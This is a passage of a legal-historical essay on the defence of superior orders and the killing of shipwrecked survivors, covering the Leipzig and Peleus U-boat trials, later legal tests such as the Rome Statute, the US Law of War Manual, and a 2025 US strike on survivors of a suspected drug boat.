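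Neumann's order came from the highest naval authority and applied to every commander in the area, so he could reasonably assume that someone had considered whether it was legal. Dithmar and Boldt took theirs from Patzig, a lieutenant who had just broken the Admiralty's instructions by torpedoing the ship. Neumann also had a reason that bore on whether his attack was lawful, because a hospital ship carrying troops and munitions would lose its protection, and he could not inspect a ship escorted by two destroyers. Patzig's officers had been able to question the survivors and had found no evidence that the ship was being misused. Even if it had been carrying munitions, it would still have been unlawful to shoot its crew in their lifeboats.

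Neumann did not fire on survivors of the Dover Castle, and the president of the court said that the charge of cruelty could not be maintained. The ship was empty when his second torpedo hit it, and destroyers took the men home. Patzig's officers, however, knew that their victims had nobody to protect them.

The two hospital ship cases came before the same court but are only partly comparable. The judges never ruled on the torpedoing of the Llandovery Castle. They acquitted one man of sinking a ship in the first case and convicted two others of helping to shoot at lifeboats in the second. If Ebermayer had also charged the sinking of the Llandovery Castle, Dithmar's advice to Patzig not to fire would have counted against him under the knowledge test, because it suggests that he knew the ship was protected. Section 47 can therefore leave an officer who warns his commander and then obeys worse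 off than one who never considered whether the order was lawful.

Neumann's acquittal also shows how a government can protect its men from punishment. If it issues the order from high up and publishes a justification, the sailors who carry it out can honestly say they believed it. Unless those who gave the order are then prosecuted, nobody is held responsible for the deaths. The Press's correspondent thought it unwise to have tried "a solitary submarine commander" for the policy of Admiral Tirpitz and his colleagues. The MP Sir J. G. Butcher pointed out in a letter to The Times that Germany had been much stricter with others. In 1916 it had executed Captain Fryatt, a British merchant officer, for trying to ram a U-boat, while admitting he had acted under orders.

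In 1945 the defence in Hamburg cited the Dover Castle case to argue that only a man who knew an order was illegal could be guilty. It wrongly claimed that Britain had accepted this principle by not objecting to the verdict. Hewart had told Parliament within three weeks of the acquittal that English law did not recognise the German rule.

### Orders that do need a library

In his remark about the library, Stevenson criticised Eck's men but also conceded that it may be unfair to punish a subordinate for obeying an order if it takes legal study to discover that the order is unlawful. In the Dover Castle case, for example, Neumann could not have judged his order properly without knowing whether the Hague Convention covered soldiers wounded on land, what counted as misuse of a hospital ship, and whether misuse of some ships entitled Germany to attack others in reprisal. Even the Reichsgericht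 did not settle these questions. Neumann would probably have been acquitted under Stevenson's test too, but less easily, since many ordinary people would think it wrong to torpedo a hospital ship whatever the Admiralty said about it.

Much of the law of submarine warfare was complicated or unsettled. Whether a commander could sink a particular merchant ship without warning depended on treaties, declared zones, the ship's armament and the enemy's own conduct. Even the Nuremberg judges, citing British and American practice, did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine protocol, according to the judgment on the PHDN website. No one could reasonably expect a torpedo mechanic to settle such questions in the few seconds after he hears the order to fire.

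Orders not to rescue survivors fall between that and an order to shoot them. In the *Trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle*, the prosecution argued that the case raised no "formidable question of international law", because a commander plainly has a duty to save a crew if he can. The judge advocate did not think anyone disputed this. But whether he can depends on the weather, the enemy and the space on board, so a sailor ordered to leave men in the water usually cannot tell whether his commander is breaking the law. Moehle said that the orders he passed on were ambiguous and that he had told commanders to follow their consciences, but the court convicted him and sentenced him to five years. As an officer explaining standing orders ashore, he had far more time to think about them than a man on deck.

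The concession applies only to subordinates. An admiral who drafts an order can send for a lawyer, and Stevenson offered no excuse to a commander who misjudges a difficult question. His test sets a very low standard for subordinates. The Leipzig judges called obviously unlawful orders "rare and exceptional", and most unlawful orders will not be obvious enough to make a subordinate guilty for obeying them. Both trials are therefore weak authority for the popular idea that a soldier commits a crime whenever he obeys an illegal order.

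### The test in later law

The Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal did not use the test. Under its article 8, superior orders could reduce a defendant's punishment but never excuse him. Other courts still had to decide how to treat junior men who had obeyed orders.

In 1947 a British military court in Hamburg tried Max Wielen and 17 others for the murder of 50 Allied airmen. The airmen had escaped from Stalag Luft III, a prison camp at Sagan, and police had shot them on Hitler's orders after their recapture. The judge advocate read out the amended manual and said its closing words applied to any defendant who "really knew" that he was helping to kill prisoners who had merely escaped. He also said it must have been obvious "to the meanest intelligence" that these were not lawful executions. This is Stevenson's test with its two parts properly separated. The court had to find that each man knew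 who the victims were, but not that he knew the law.

The prosecutor drew the distinction too much in the accused's favour by conceding that men who believed the prisoners were spies or saboteurs should go free. The United Nations War Crimes Commission objected that even a spy is entitled to a trial. A mistake would help the accused only if the killing would have been lawful had their beliefs been true, for instance if they thought a court had condemned the prisoners to death.

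Counsel also argued that Hitler's word was law in Germany, so their clients faced punishment whether they obeyed or refused. The Commission replied that nobody had produced a statute giving his spoken commands the force of law. It added that if a leader's order excused all his subordinates, only Hitler could have been punished for the 50 murders. The same objection applies to Neumann's acquittal.

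The best-known version of the test comes from Israel. In October 1956 border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers who were coming home from work after a curfew they had not heard about. Judge Benjamin Halevy, of the military court that tried the policemen, held that a warning flies "like a black flag" above a manifestly unlawful order. Like Stevenson, he distinguished such an order from one whose illegality only legal experts can detect. But his test also appeals to the conscience, since he described an illegality that pierces the eye and revolts the heart, if the eye is not blind and the heart is not corrupt. Because of that proviso, a man cannot defend himself by saying that his upbringing blunted his conscience.

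German judges later faced that problem directly in a 1992 case about two young East German border guards who had shot a man climbing the Berlin Wall. According to the judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), the trial court thought the guards' instructors might have described any attempt to cross the Wall as a crime, without distinguishing serious cases from minor ones. East German law excused a soldier who obeyed orders unless the order obviously broke the law. The Federal Court upheld the convictions, holding that killing an unarmed fugitive with sustained fire was so terrible, and so far beyond rational justification, that even an indoctrinated person could see it was forbidden. The judges thus asked whether the order was obviously unlawful, whereas the Reichsgericht had asked whether the accused knew it was unlawful.

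Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, combines the two tests. Superior orders excuse a defendant only if he was legally bound to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. He must satisfy all three conditions. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. For a man with a legal duty to obey, the results compare as follows, taking the Leipzig and Hamburg tests at their word:

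| The man and the order | Leipzig | Hamburg | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows it is unlawful, and this is obvious | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| He knows it is unlawful, though this is not obvious | Guilty | Excused | Guilty |
| He believes it lawful, though it is obviously not | Excused | Guilty | Guilty |
| He believes it lawful, and the illegality is not obvious | Excused | Excused | Excused |

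The article removes the weakness of each older test, so the indoctrinated sailor and the silent lawyer would now both be guilty. Neumann might still be acquitted, depending on whether the judges thought his order manifestly unlawful.

### Was it obvious at the time?

All these courts relied on the claim that ordinary people could see such an order was unlawful. That claim deserves some suspicion, because judges make it years later, in peacetime, about men whose conduct has already disgusted them.

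Dithmar, Boldt, Hoffmann and Weisspfennig all obeyed, though they were officers and one was a doctor. It is odd that none of them refused if the order's illegality was plain to the most rudimentary intelligence, but obedience is poor evidence of what a man believed. People often do what they know to be wrong when a commander is standing beside them. Lenz told Eck that he disagreed with the order and later fired anyway. The Leipzig judges thought that refusing would have taken unusual resolve, which implies that Dithmar and Boldt understood the order was wrong but lacked the courage to refuse.

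Germans who criticised the verdict after 1921 did not necessarily think it was permissible to shoot people in lifeboats. Neuner writes that members of the navy repeatedly argued against the judgment. In 1922 Andreas Michelsen, who had commanded the U-boat arm late in the war, published a collection of legal and military opinions and asked in its title whether the verdict was a *Fehlspruch*, a wrong decision. The Fifth Senate's acquittal of the two men in 1928 encouraged the view that it was. At the trial, Saalwächter disputed that the officers could have refused to obey, but the Morning Post's report in Papers Past shows that he would not defend the shooting itself.

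The general public seems to have reacted in much the same way. According to van der Heyden, Germans met reports of such crimes mainly with astonishment and scepticism, because the stories did not fit their image of the honourable German soldier. People who thought it lawful to kill shipwrecked sailors would have had no need to doubt the reports. A review of *Die Affäre Patzig*, van der Heyden's 2021 book on the case, describes submarine warfare as an "ethically grey area" for contemporaries, but it links this to surprise attacks by boats that then vanished, not to the treatment of survivors.

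Allied conduct is a more serious problem. The Hamburg defence promised to prove that both sides had come to regard attacks on survivors as permissible in an emergency, but it failed. However, German lawyers in October 1945 had no access to British or American files, which contained a good deal of relevant material.

*The Wehrmacht War Crimes Bureau, 1939-1945*, by the historian Alfred de Zayas (1989), describes a complaint made early in 1943 by a captured U-boat commander, Hans Diedrich von Tiesenhausen. He said that British aircraft had kept attacking after his boat showed a white flag and had machine-gunned his shipwrecked crew. Patrick Dean, a Foreign Office legal adviser, recommended against forwarding the protest to the neutral power that looked after German interests. He had already argued that aircraft should keep attacking a surrendering submarine unless Allied ships were near enough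 to capture it, and that Britain should conceal this policy as far as possible for fear of reprisals against its own sailors.

The Air Ministry nevertheless drafted an instruction that "in no circumstances" were pilots to attack a U-boat's crew in the water. Dean objected on 28 May 1943 that an attack could be justifiable in some cases, for example when the men were swimming towards an enemy warship. So a British government lawyer with a library at hand did not think the ban was absolute. But he had in mind naval men about to rejoin the enemy's forces, whereas Eck's victims on the Peleus were merchant sailors on rafts in mid-ocean. Dean also lost the argument, and the ministry's wording was as simple as any rule the Leipzig judges could have had in mind.

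De Zayas also writes that British aircraft machine-gunned the shipwrecked crew of U-852 on 3 May 1944. The coast of Somaliland was in British hands, so the men could not have joined other German forces there, and the British soon captured them. If this is right, the accused in Hamburg had themselves suffered the kind of attack they were on trial for, but the Commission's report of the case does not mention it. The attack came seven weeks after the Peleus was sunk, so it cannot have affected what Eck's men thought in March, but it does make the prosecutor's appeal to the standards of "decent nations all over the world" uncomfortable to read.

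Three earlier incidents are better known:

- In July 1941 the British submarine Torbay, under Anthony Miers, sank small vessels carrying German troops near Crete. Miers recorded in his patrol report that he had turned a machine gun on soldiers in a rubber raft to stop them getting back to their ship.
- In January 1943 the American submarine Wahoo, under Dudley Morton, sank the transport Buyo Maru off New Guinea and fired on its boats. Morton maintained that men in them had fired at him. The ship was carrying Indian prisoners of war as well as Japanese soldiers.
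- In March 1943 American and Australian aircraft and American torpedo boats destroyed a Japanese troop convoy in the Bismarck Sea. Over the following days they attacked survivors in boats, on rafts and in the water, to keep them from reaching New Guinea and joining the fighting there.

No Allied court tried anyone for these attacks. Miers received the Victoria Cross for a later patrol, and Morton the Navy Cross for the patrol on which he sank the Buyo Maru. A defence lawyer with all this evidence could have shown that the Allies broke the rule, or at least came very close to breaking it, and did not punish the men responsible. He could also have argued that crews on several sides had carried out such orders without thinking them obviously illegal.

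He would still have had trouble proving a new custom. States change customary law through general practice combined with a belief that the practice is lawful, and that belief is missing here. After the Torbay incident, Admiral Max Horton, who commanded Britain's submarines, warned the Admiralty that as far as he knew the Germans had not fired on men in the water, but that they might now feel entitled to. The Admiralty told Miers not to do it again. Dean wanted secrecy, and the Air Ministry banned the practice. None of these officials behaved as though Britain were openly exercising a right. The defence's best argument is the Bismarck Sea, where the attacks were large and deliberate. But the justification there was that trained soldiers were within reach of a battlefield. Even if a court accepted that, it would not cover killing a merchant crew hundreds of miles from land.

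These incidents weaken Stevenson's claim that the illegality would be obvious to the most rudimentary intelligence. They suggest that hatred, fear or a plausible military reason can keep quite intelligent men from seeing that an act is illegal, especially when the people in the water are enemy soldiers. The circumstances were less confusing on both U-boats. Patzig's officers had questioned the medical staff and merchant seamen in the lifeboats. Eck's men knew they had sunk a merchant ship, and one of its officers had stood on their deck.

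There is also direct evidence that men at the time saw something wrong. Both crews were depressed afterwards, and the report in Papers Past adds that the men of U-86 were uneasy about the possible consequences. This evidence is limited because a man can be sickened by an act he believes is lawful, and Lenz is not recorded as telling Eck that the order was illegal. But under the amended manual an act had to offend "the general sentiment of humanity" as well as break an undisputed rule, and the crews' distress is good evidence that the killings offended that sentiment.

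The best evidence for the rule against killing survivors is the testimony of Schnee, a witness for Eck, that a standing order forbade it. The German navy had therefore already told its sailors that killing survivors was unlawful, and they did not need to learn it from a treaty or a professor.

The men's conduct and defences also suggest that they knew it was unlawful to shoot shipwrecked sailors. Patzig swore his crew to silence. Counsel in both trials were prepared to argue that the law allowed more than the prosecution supposed, but none of the men on trial claimed that he had thought he was entitled to shoot survivors. Instead, they disputed what they had been shooting at. Schwender said that he had fired at wreckage, Eck that he was aiming at the rafts, and Weisspfennig that his machine gun was not an offensive weapon on this occasion. For Schwender, a teenage seaman firing in the dark,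 this was a much more serious defence than the plea that he had obeyed orders.

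## The rule today and who counts as shipwrecked

The judges in Leipzig and Hamburg had to take the ban on killing survivors from custom and from a regulation on land warfare, but the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, which replaced the Hague Convention of 1907 on war at sea, states it outright. Article 12 requires states to respect and protect shipwrecked members of the armed forces "in all circumstances" and prohibits any attempt on their lives. *The Updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2018) traces the article to a draft that a commission of experts adopted in 1937. States were due to discuss the draft in 1940, but the war prevented this.

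The 1907 duty to look for survivors applied only "so far as military interests permit". Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 dropped that phrase. After each engagement, both sides must take "all possible measures" without delay to search for the shipwrecked and collect them. Demeyere and colleagues describe this as a duty to act with due diligence, so a submarine commander with no room on board does not have to take survivors in. The Fourth Geneva Convention, on civilians, still requires a state to assist the shipwrecked only as far as military considerations allow. The drafters of 1949 were therefore willing to limit a duty to help, but they wrote no such limit into the ban on killing.

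A commander today would find it much harder to argue, as Eck did, that operational necessity made such a killing lawful. He might still have a personal excuse under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, which covers a person under threat of imminent death who acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid that threat and does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. This is close to Stevenson's reservation about killing to save one's own life, though Eck probably could not have shown that he faced imminent death.

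The Second Convention covers the crews of merchant ships belonging to the warring states, so it would have protected the men of the Peleus. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, extends the protection to all civilians. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. In other armed conflicts, such as civil wars, article 3 of the Geneva Conventions forbids the murder of anyone who is not taking part in the fighting, for whatever reason. The Second Convention's version of this article expressly mentions the shipwrecked.

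### In peril on the water

Most lawyers now use the definition in Article 8 of the protocol. *Shipwrecked*, a glossary entry by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), follows it closely. Shipwrecked people are those "in peril at sea or in other waters" because some misfortune has struck them or their ship or aircraft, provided that they commit no hostile act. Applying the definition to a particular person means asking whether he is in peril, whether he has committed a hostile act, and whether anything has since ended his protection.

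The cause of the peril does not matter, so a pilot who comes down in the sea is as shipwrecked as a sailor from a torpedoed ship. Demeyere and colleagues would also include people in lakes and rivers. The person does not have to be wounded or to have surrendered. An uninjured marine in a life jacket counts because the sea has put him out of action, but a combat diver does not because he is in the water by choice.

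People in a lifeboat are still in peril. The boat keeps them alive until someone finds them, but it does not normally get them to safety. Under the submarine protocol of 1936, a ship's boats already counted as a place of safety only in favourable conditions.

People on a damaged vessel that may still be usable are harder to classify. Sailors who keep firing the guns of a burning ship are not shipwrecked, and neither are those steering a holed boat home under its own power. Men holding on to a capsized hull plainly are. If they turn it over, restart the engine and sail on, they are no longer in peril, and an enemy who was entitled to attack them before can do so again. Until then they are still in the water with a boat that does not work, and it would be strange if they lost the protection of shipwreck by trying to survive.

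### Hostile acts and the ability to commit them

A survivor who fires at the enemy loses his protection while he is fighting, but the others in his boat keep theirs, although they may die when the enemy fires back. Morton's claim that men in the Buyo Maru's boats had shot at him mattered because, if true, it would have justified shooting at those men, but not at every boat.

Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, to be hors de combat. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They are protected only if they abstain from hostile acts and do not try to escape.

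Shipwreck is missing from that list, and article 8 has no condition about escape. Some military lawyers nevertheless apply the condition to the shipwrecked, so that a soldier who swims for his own lines becomes a target again. This makes some sense where trained troops are within reach of a battlefield, as in the Bismarck Sea. But if applied too freely, the condition would count against any survivors who try to get away from the vessel that sank them, as the men in the Llandovery Castle's last boat did when they hoisted a sail.

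Calling for help is not a hostile act. The law expects the shipwrecked to seek rescue and protects them during it, so it would make no sense for them to lose protection by waving, lighting a flare or using a radio. But the content of a message can make it hostile. A man on a raft who radios an enemy submarine's position so that aircraft can bomb it has rejoined the battle. Similarly, *Hors De Combat* (2024), an article by Major Adam Reitz for the Lieber Institute at West Point, suggests that a wounded soldier on land is still in the fight if he is spotting for others or directing their movements.

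Under this distinction, an attacker needs some evidence of what the survivor is signalling. The mere possibility that he has a radio cannot be enough, because most ships' boats and many life rafts now carry one, so the exception would cover nearly every survivor.

### When protection ends

A survivor remains protected during the rescue, until he acquires another status. If the enemy picks him up, he becomes a prisoner of war or another kind of protected detainee. If his own side takes him aboard a warship, he is once again a combatant on a military target. The enemy may attack the warship even while it is taking people out of the sea, but may not attack the people still in the water.

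Survivors are therefore protected even if they might fight again once they get home. Counsel in Leipzig used that possibility to argue against protection, and Patzig repeated the argument in 1926. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*, an analysis in an American online law journal, states that no exception exists for people who might escape or whose own forces might rescue them. They become targets only if they continue to fight. A commander who worries about their return may capture them or attack the warship that comes for them. He may still meet them in battle later, a real disadvantage that the states accepted when they wrote the rule.

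The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to kill a person who is hors de combat. A prosecutor must show that the accused knew the facts that gave the victim this status, but not that he knew the legal term for it. The Case Matrix Network's evidence guide, which breaks international crimes down into points that a prosecutor has to prove, lists laying down arms and raising one's hands as evidence of an intention to surrender. The guide treats surrender as one of several alternatives, so a shipwrecked man still counts as shipwrecked even if he has not raised his hands.

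### What the American manual tells its readers

The US Defense Department first published its Law of War Manual in June 2015. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the department's notice of the third update, describes the manual as authoritative legal guidance for department personnel. That update dates from July 2023 and still appears to be the current edition.

Paragraph 18.3.2.1 of the manual requires subordinates to refuse orders when the conduct is clearly illegal or when they actually know that it is, which combines the Hamburg and Leipzig tests. Its only example is that "orders to fire upon the shipwrecked would be clearly illegal". According to Just Security, the manual cites and quotes the Llandovery Castle judgment in support. Just Security also quotes the judgment at length, but its account of the case ends with the sentencing and omits the 1928 acquittal. The American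 rule binds American personnel regardless of that later German decision.

Elsewhere the manual makes the same concession as Stevenson. Subordinates need not screen their orders for "questionable points of legality" and may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

The illustration settles what a sailor must do once he accepts that the people in front of him are shipwrecked. Paragraph 5.9.4 addresses whether they are, but less satisfactorily. It first says that attacking people whom wounds, sickness or shipwreck have left helpless is dishonourable and inhumane, then adds that a person must be "wholly disabled from fighting" to be protected. Taken literally, that could exclude almost anyone who is conscious. The manual refers readers to the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules of 1863, but Reitz points out that the code does not define the phrase either.

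Reitz, who teaches at the US Army's legal school, gives military lawyers this paragraph and asks whether an advancing infantryman may still be attacked after he is shot in the thigh, drops his weapon, reaches for his first-aid kit and screams for a medic. Most of the class say yes, usually because his gun is close by. When Reitz makes the wounded man an American, most say that he is out of the fight. Reitz gives no numbers, and the manual's wording cannot be the only cause of the difference, since people generally judge their own side more kindly. Still, a test that lets trained lawyers reach both answers on the same facts gives little protection to an enemy. Reitz would replace the sentence with the language of article 41 and presume that anyone who is clearly wounded is hors de combat.

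His article is about wounds, but the same difficulty arises at sea. A swimmer can usually still throw a punch or press a button on a radio, so he is not literally "wholly disabled". The better reading is that he is disabled as long as he can do little in the water except stay afloat. The paragraph also advises people who want protection to make their condition clear if they can, but a swimmer has few ways to do that other than waving.

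### The strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. The first strike appeared to kill nine of the eleven people on board. Turse (2025) describes what followed in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, a report for The Intercept based on the accounts of people who had watched the video or heard official briefings about it. The two survivors climbed onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. About 45 minutes after the men had gone into the water, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered another strike. One missile hit the wreck, two more sank what was left of it, and neither man survived.

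Nobody seriously disputes that Bradley ordered the second strike, but there is a dispute about what the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told him beforehand. The Washington Post, as quoted by Just Security, cited two people with direct knowledge of the operation who said that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody and that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with it. CNN's sources said Hegseth gave his order before the operation, and one of them did not know whether Hegseth was aware of any survivors when Bradley ordered the second strike.

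Hegseth called the Post's report "fake news". In a statement carried by *A US strike on a suspected drug boat has the military in the hot seat*, he said the operations complied with the law of armed conflict and had been approved by the best military and civilian lawyers. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Bradley had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. After a closed briefing in early December, members of Congress from both parties said Bradley had denied being ordered to kill everyone.

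The difference matters because an order to leave no survivors is itself unlawful. Lawyers call it a *denial of quarter*, and the American manual prohibits it in every kind of armed conflict. But an order to attack a boat with enough force to kill everyone on it is not necessarily an order to kill anyone who survives. The phrase the Post's source used could mean either.

### Which law applied

All of this assumes that there was an armed conflict. The administration told Congress that the United States was in one or more armed conflicts with 24 organisations in Latin America. The lawyers writing in Just Security reject this. They argue that no state was fighting the United States through the traffickers, that the groups were not organised armed forces in the legal sense, and that there had been no hostilities between them and the United States amounting to a war. On this view, the killings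 could not be war crimes, and the stricter law of peacetime applied. Under that law, the authorities may normally use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Both strikes would then be unlawful killings, and the federal murder statute would apply.

This analysis seems right, but the disagreement does not help anyone defend the second strike. If there was no armed conflict, the United States had no more right to kill the two men on the hull than to kill the eleven in the boat. The administration must argue that there was one to justify the first strike, but in an armed conflict the ban on attacking the shipwrecked also applies, and that ban is the strongest rule against the second strike.

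### The two men on the hull

The administration's defenders therefore have to show that the men were not shipwrecked, that they had lost their protection, or that they were not the target.

Six people who saw the video told Turse that the men were shipwrecked, helpless or clearly in distress. Senator Tom Cotton, who also watched it, said they were trying to turn over a boat still loaded with drugs so they could stay in the fight. Both descriptions could be accurate, since men in distress will naturally try to right their boat. Even on Cotton's account, they had not succeeded and were still in peril when the missile hit them. Righting a boat is also not an act of violence.

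Five people familiar with Bradley's briefings understood the waving as a signal for help, rescue or surrender. An American official who knew Bradley's thinking told Turse that the admiral did not see it as a "two-arm surrender". He may have been right about the gesture, which is hard to interpret from the air. But shipwrecked people have a claim to protection separate from that of people who surrender, and they do not need to make any gesture. If the official reported Bradley's reasoning correctly, Bradley was wrong to look for a surrender gesture.

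The Post's sources gave another reason, saying Bradley argued on a secure call that the two men remained legitimate targets because they could, in theory, summon accomplices to collect them and the drugs. That would make a possible call for rescue a hostile act. At most, the accomplices' arrival might have saved the drugs and let the two men return to smuggling, and the law does not allow anyone to kill shipwrecked people to prevent their rescue.

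The better argument is that Bradley was aiming at the wreck and its cargo, as Leavitt's statement suggests. On the administration's theory, drugs sustain the enemy's war effort, so a hull that still contained them might be a target in its own right, and the men's deaths would be incidental. Many lawyers would deny that a cargo of drugs is a military target. Even if it is, an attacker must take feasible precautions to spare protected people and may not cause incidental deaths that are excessive relative to what he expects to gain. The wreck drifted under American surveillance for 45 minutes. A defender of the strike would have to explain why nobody could pick the men up first, or at least keep watching, and why destroying the cargo at that moment was worth two lives. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the statement attributed to Bradley that the *survivors* were legitimate targets.

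### Bradley's claim and Eck's

Eck, too, worried about what survivors might signal. He had not seen anyone send a message and, as far as the published accounts show, neither had Bradley. Both men also had time to spare, which weakens the claim that survivors might signal. If the men on the hull had a working radio, they had already had about 45 minutes to use it.

Bradley's case differs from Eck's in the danger to his own side. Eck feared that a signal would bring aircraft to sink his submarine and drown his crew. Bradley was at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and no one seems to have suggested that a call from the hull would have endangered any American. His claim is closer to the one made for Patzig, that survivors must die so that they cannot serve the enemy again. It is a weaker excuse than Eck's, since Eck could at least say that he was trying to keep his own men alive.

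The two commanders also differed in what they could see. Eck fired at night and maintained that nobody was on the rafts when he began, while Bradley's side had film of two men on top of the hull. In Bradley's favour, his superiors had told him that he was fighting a war in which the cargo itself was dangerous, whereas Eck's rafts were of value only to the men on them. Bradley also asked for legal advice before he acted.

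The Wire's *Precedent Points to a US War Crime in the Caribbean*, a commentary on the strike, applies the Peleus case to it and quotes Stevenson's remark about the most rudimentary intelligence. That remark is relevant to the people who carried out Bradley's order. Bradley was in Eck's position, and the Hamburg court left no ruling on Eck's plea of necessity that anyone can apply. The precedent also can't settle whether the strike took place in an armed conflict, a question no one needed to ask in 1944. The case against Bradley's order is stronger if it starts from the Geneva Conventions and the Pentagon's own manual.

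### A lawyer within reach

Stevenson thought it unfair to expect a sailor to have a professor of international law at his side, but Bradley did have a legal adviser. Turse reports that during the 45 minutes, Bradley consulted Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, his command's senior lawyer. Her exact answer is not public. A member of Congress who attended a classified briefing said that, by Bradley's account, she considered another strike lawful and nobody in the room objected. A Special Operations Command spokeswoman confirmed only that he sought his lawyer's advice and then made a decision.

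If Hamaguchi did approve the strike, that is some evidence that Bradley believed it was lawful, and under the Leipzig test an honest belief could have cleared a subordinate. That belief would not help him if the illegality was manifest, a limit that the Rome Statute's article on superior orders also sets. Four former military lawyers sharply criticised the official defence of the strike in comments to Turse. A Just Security article finds it hard to imagine that those involved did not know the orders were unlawful, and argues that the claim becomes less plausible the more training and experience a person has. This may be too confident about people whose government had told them they were at war and whose command's lawyer had apparently approved the strike. Neumann was acquitted in 1921 partly because the German Admiralty had given him similar reassurance.

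The people who launched the missiles could make the same argument with more force, especially if they knew that a lawyer had been consulted. They were entitled to presume that most orders were lawful. However, Neumann's order raised disputed questions about how hospital ships were being used, whereas the American manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as its example of an order to refuse.

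## Which facts made the orders plainly unlawful, and where those facts could be seen

The American manual tells sailors to refuse an order to fire on the shipwrecked, but a commander who wants survivors dead has good reason to word the order differently. Eck told his men to destroy rafts and wreckage. Nobody at the Leipzig trial repeated the words of Patzig's order to fire. To recognise either order as unlawful, a man at the gun had to supply facts that his commander had left out, and an AI system asked to judge the order would have needed the same facts.

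The *order text* is the wording of a command, without the facts of the scene around it. Someone on deck could see or hear some of those facts. Others came from what the submarine had done earlier that night, or from how the people on board behaved. A lookout, a mechanic below deck and a clerk reading the log a week later would each have known different facts.

### Nine facts from the two trials

Some of the facts used against the accused made the killing unlawful, while others only helped to prove that the men knew what they were doing. Patzig's false chart, for example, did not harm anyone in the lifeboats, but it helped convince the judges that he had something to hide.

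| Fact | Llandovery Castle | Peleus | Makes the act unlawful, or proves knowledge? | Where it could be seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpless victims | Seamen and medical staff in lifeboats | Merchant seamen on rafts and wreckage | Makes it unlawful | The scene |
| Knowledge that people were there | The Germans had stopped two boats and questioned people from them | Eck saw lights and heard shouting; Lenz questioned a ship's officer | Proves knowledge | The boat's recent history; the scene |
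| No return fire | None reported | None reported | Makes it unlawful, since a hostile act ends protection | The scene |
| No military target | No enemy warship nearby | Disputed: Eck called the rafts a danger | Makes it unlawful | The scene; Eck's order text suggested that there was a target |
| Killing as opposed to failing to rescue | Twelve to fourteen shells | Machine guns, grenades and ramming | Makes it unlawful | Order text, in part; people's conduct |
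| Long duration | Short firing, after about an hour's search for evidence | About five hours at the scene, not all of it firing | Proves knowledge and weakens a plea of necessity | The boat's recent history, as time passed |
| Secrecy | Patzig sent the crew below, falsified the chart and demanded silence | Eck hid the sinking from aircraft but spoke to his crew about it | Proves knowledge | People's conduct, mostly afterwards |
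| Objection by crew | To the torpedoing only | Lenz told Eck that he disagreed | Proves knowledge | People's conduct |
| Conflict with standing orders | The torpedoing broke orders on hospital ships; the judges cited no order on lifeboats | An order from the outbreak of war forbade killing survivors | Proves knowledge | Order text and scene together |

The hardest fact to classify is whether the crew knew that people were there. A man on a raft is protected because he is shipwrecked, whether or not the gunner has noticed him. But people whose presence nobody on board had reason to suspect cannot make an order plainly unlawful.

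The text of the orders shows little about any of these facts. Eck's men could tell from the word "destroy" that they were to do more than sail away, but not that people would be in the line of fire. Someone has to know who is on the rafts to see that an order to destroy them conflicts with the standing order against killing survivors.

Two of the facts that made the act unlawful were that nobody shot back and no enemy warship was near. Written records are a poor guide to such facts, because an officer keeping a log notes the shots his boat receives but seldom records that there were none. People on the spot notice much more easily when something is missing, which is how Popitz guessed the gun's target from his bunk.

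### Removing the facts one at a time

If Eck had fired for two minutes and then left at full speed, his plea of necessity would have been stronger, because Stevenson's main objection was that he stayed for five hours, but the order would still have been plainly unlawful. U-86 fired at most fourteen shells, and the Leipzig judges never suggested that a short bombardment was less obviously criminal than a long one. The long stay mattered more to the guilt of individual men, because each hour gave them another chance to notice what they were shooting at.

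Secrecy was not essential either. If Patzig had logged the shelling and reported it to Berlin, he would still have killed the people in the boats. The judges drew much of their evidence about the gun's target from his concealment, but an honest log would have supplied that evidence instead. Secrecy is also a poor warning sign on a submarine, because commanders routinely hide things from the enemy. Eck, for example, had orders to stay concealed. Patzig's secrecy was suspicious because he was hiding the night's events from his own Admiralty.

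Nobody on U-86 is known to have objected to the firing, but the court still convicted Dithmar and Boldt. Eck's order would have been just as unlawful if Lenz had not protested. An objection is useful to the other men because it shows that someone with similar information thinks the order is wrong. But officers also object to lawful orders that they consider dangerous or stupid, and silence on a submarine is weak evidence that the crew thought an order was lawful.

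The Leipzig judges did not rely on any naval order against shelling lifeboats, as they thought professional officers did not need one. Without the standing order that Schnee described, the Hamburg prosecution would have had a little less proof of what Eck's men knew, but the law would have been the same. It is harder to say what would have followed if U-boat Command had openly ordered crews to kill survivors. The men could have cited their superiors' policy, as Neumann did, but killing survivors would have been much more obviously wrong than what Neumann did.

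Whether an order to fire on boats is plainly unlawful depends on whether the people in them are helpless. If the boats around U-86 had been launches carrying an armed boarding party, Patzig could have given the order in the same words and it would have been routine.

Gunfire from the survivors would have made less difference. If someone on a raft had shot at U-852, Eck's men could have shot back at him, and others beside him might have died. But his shots would not have justified destroying every other raft and piece of wreckage, so an order to destroy them would still have been plainly unlawful if the men knew people were on them.

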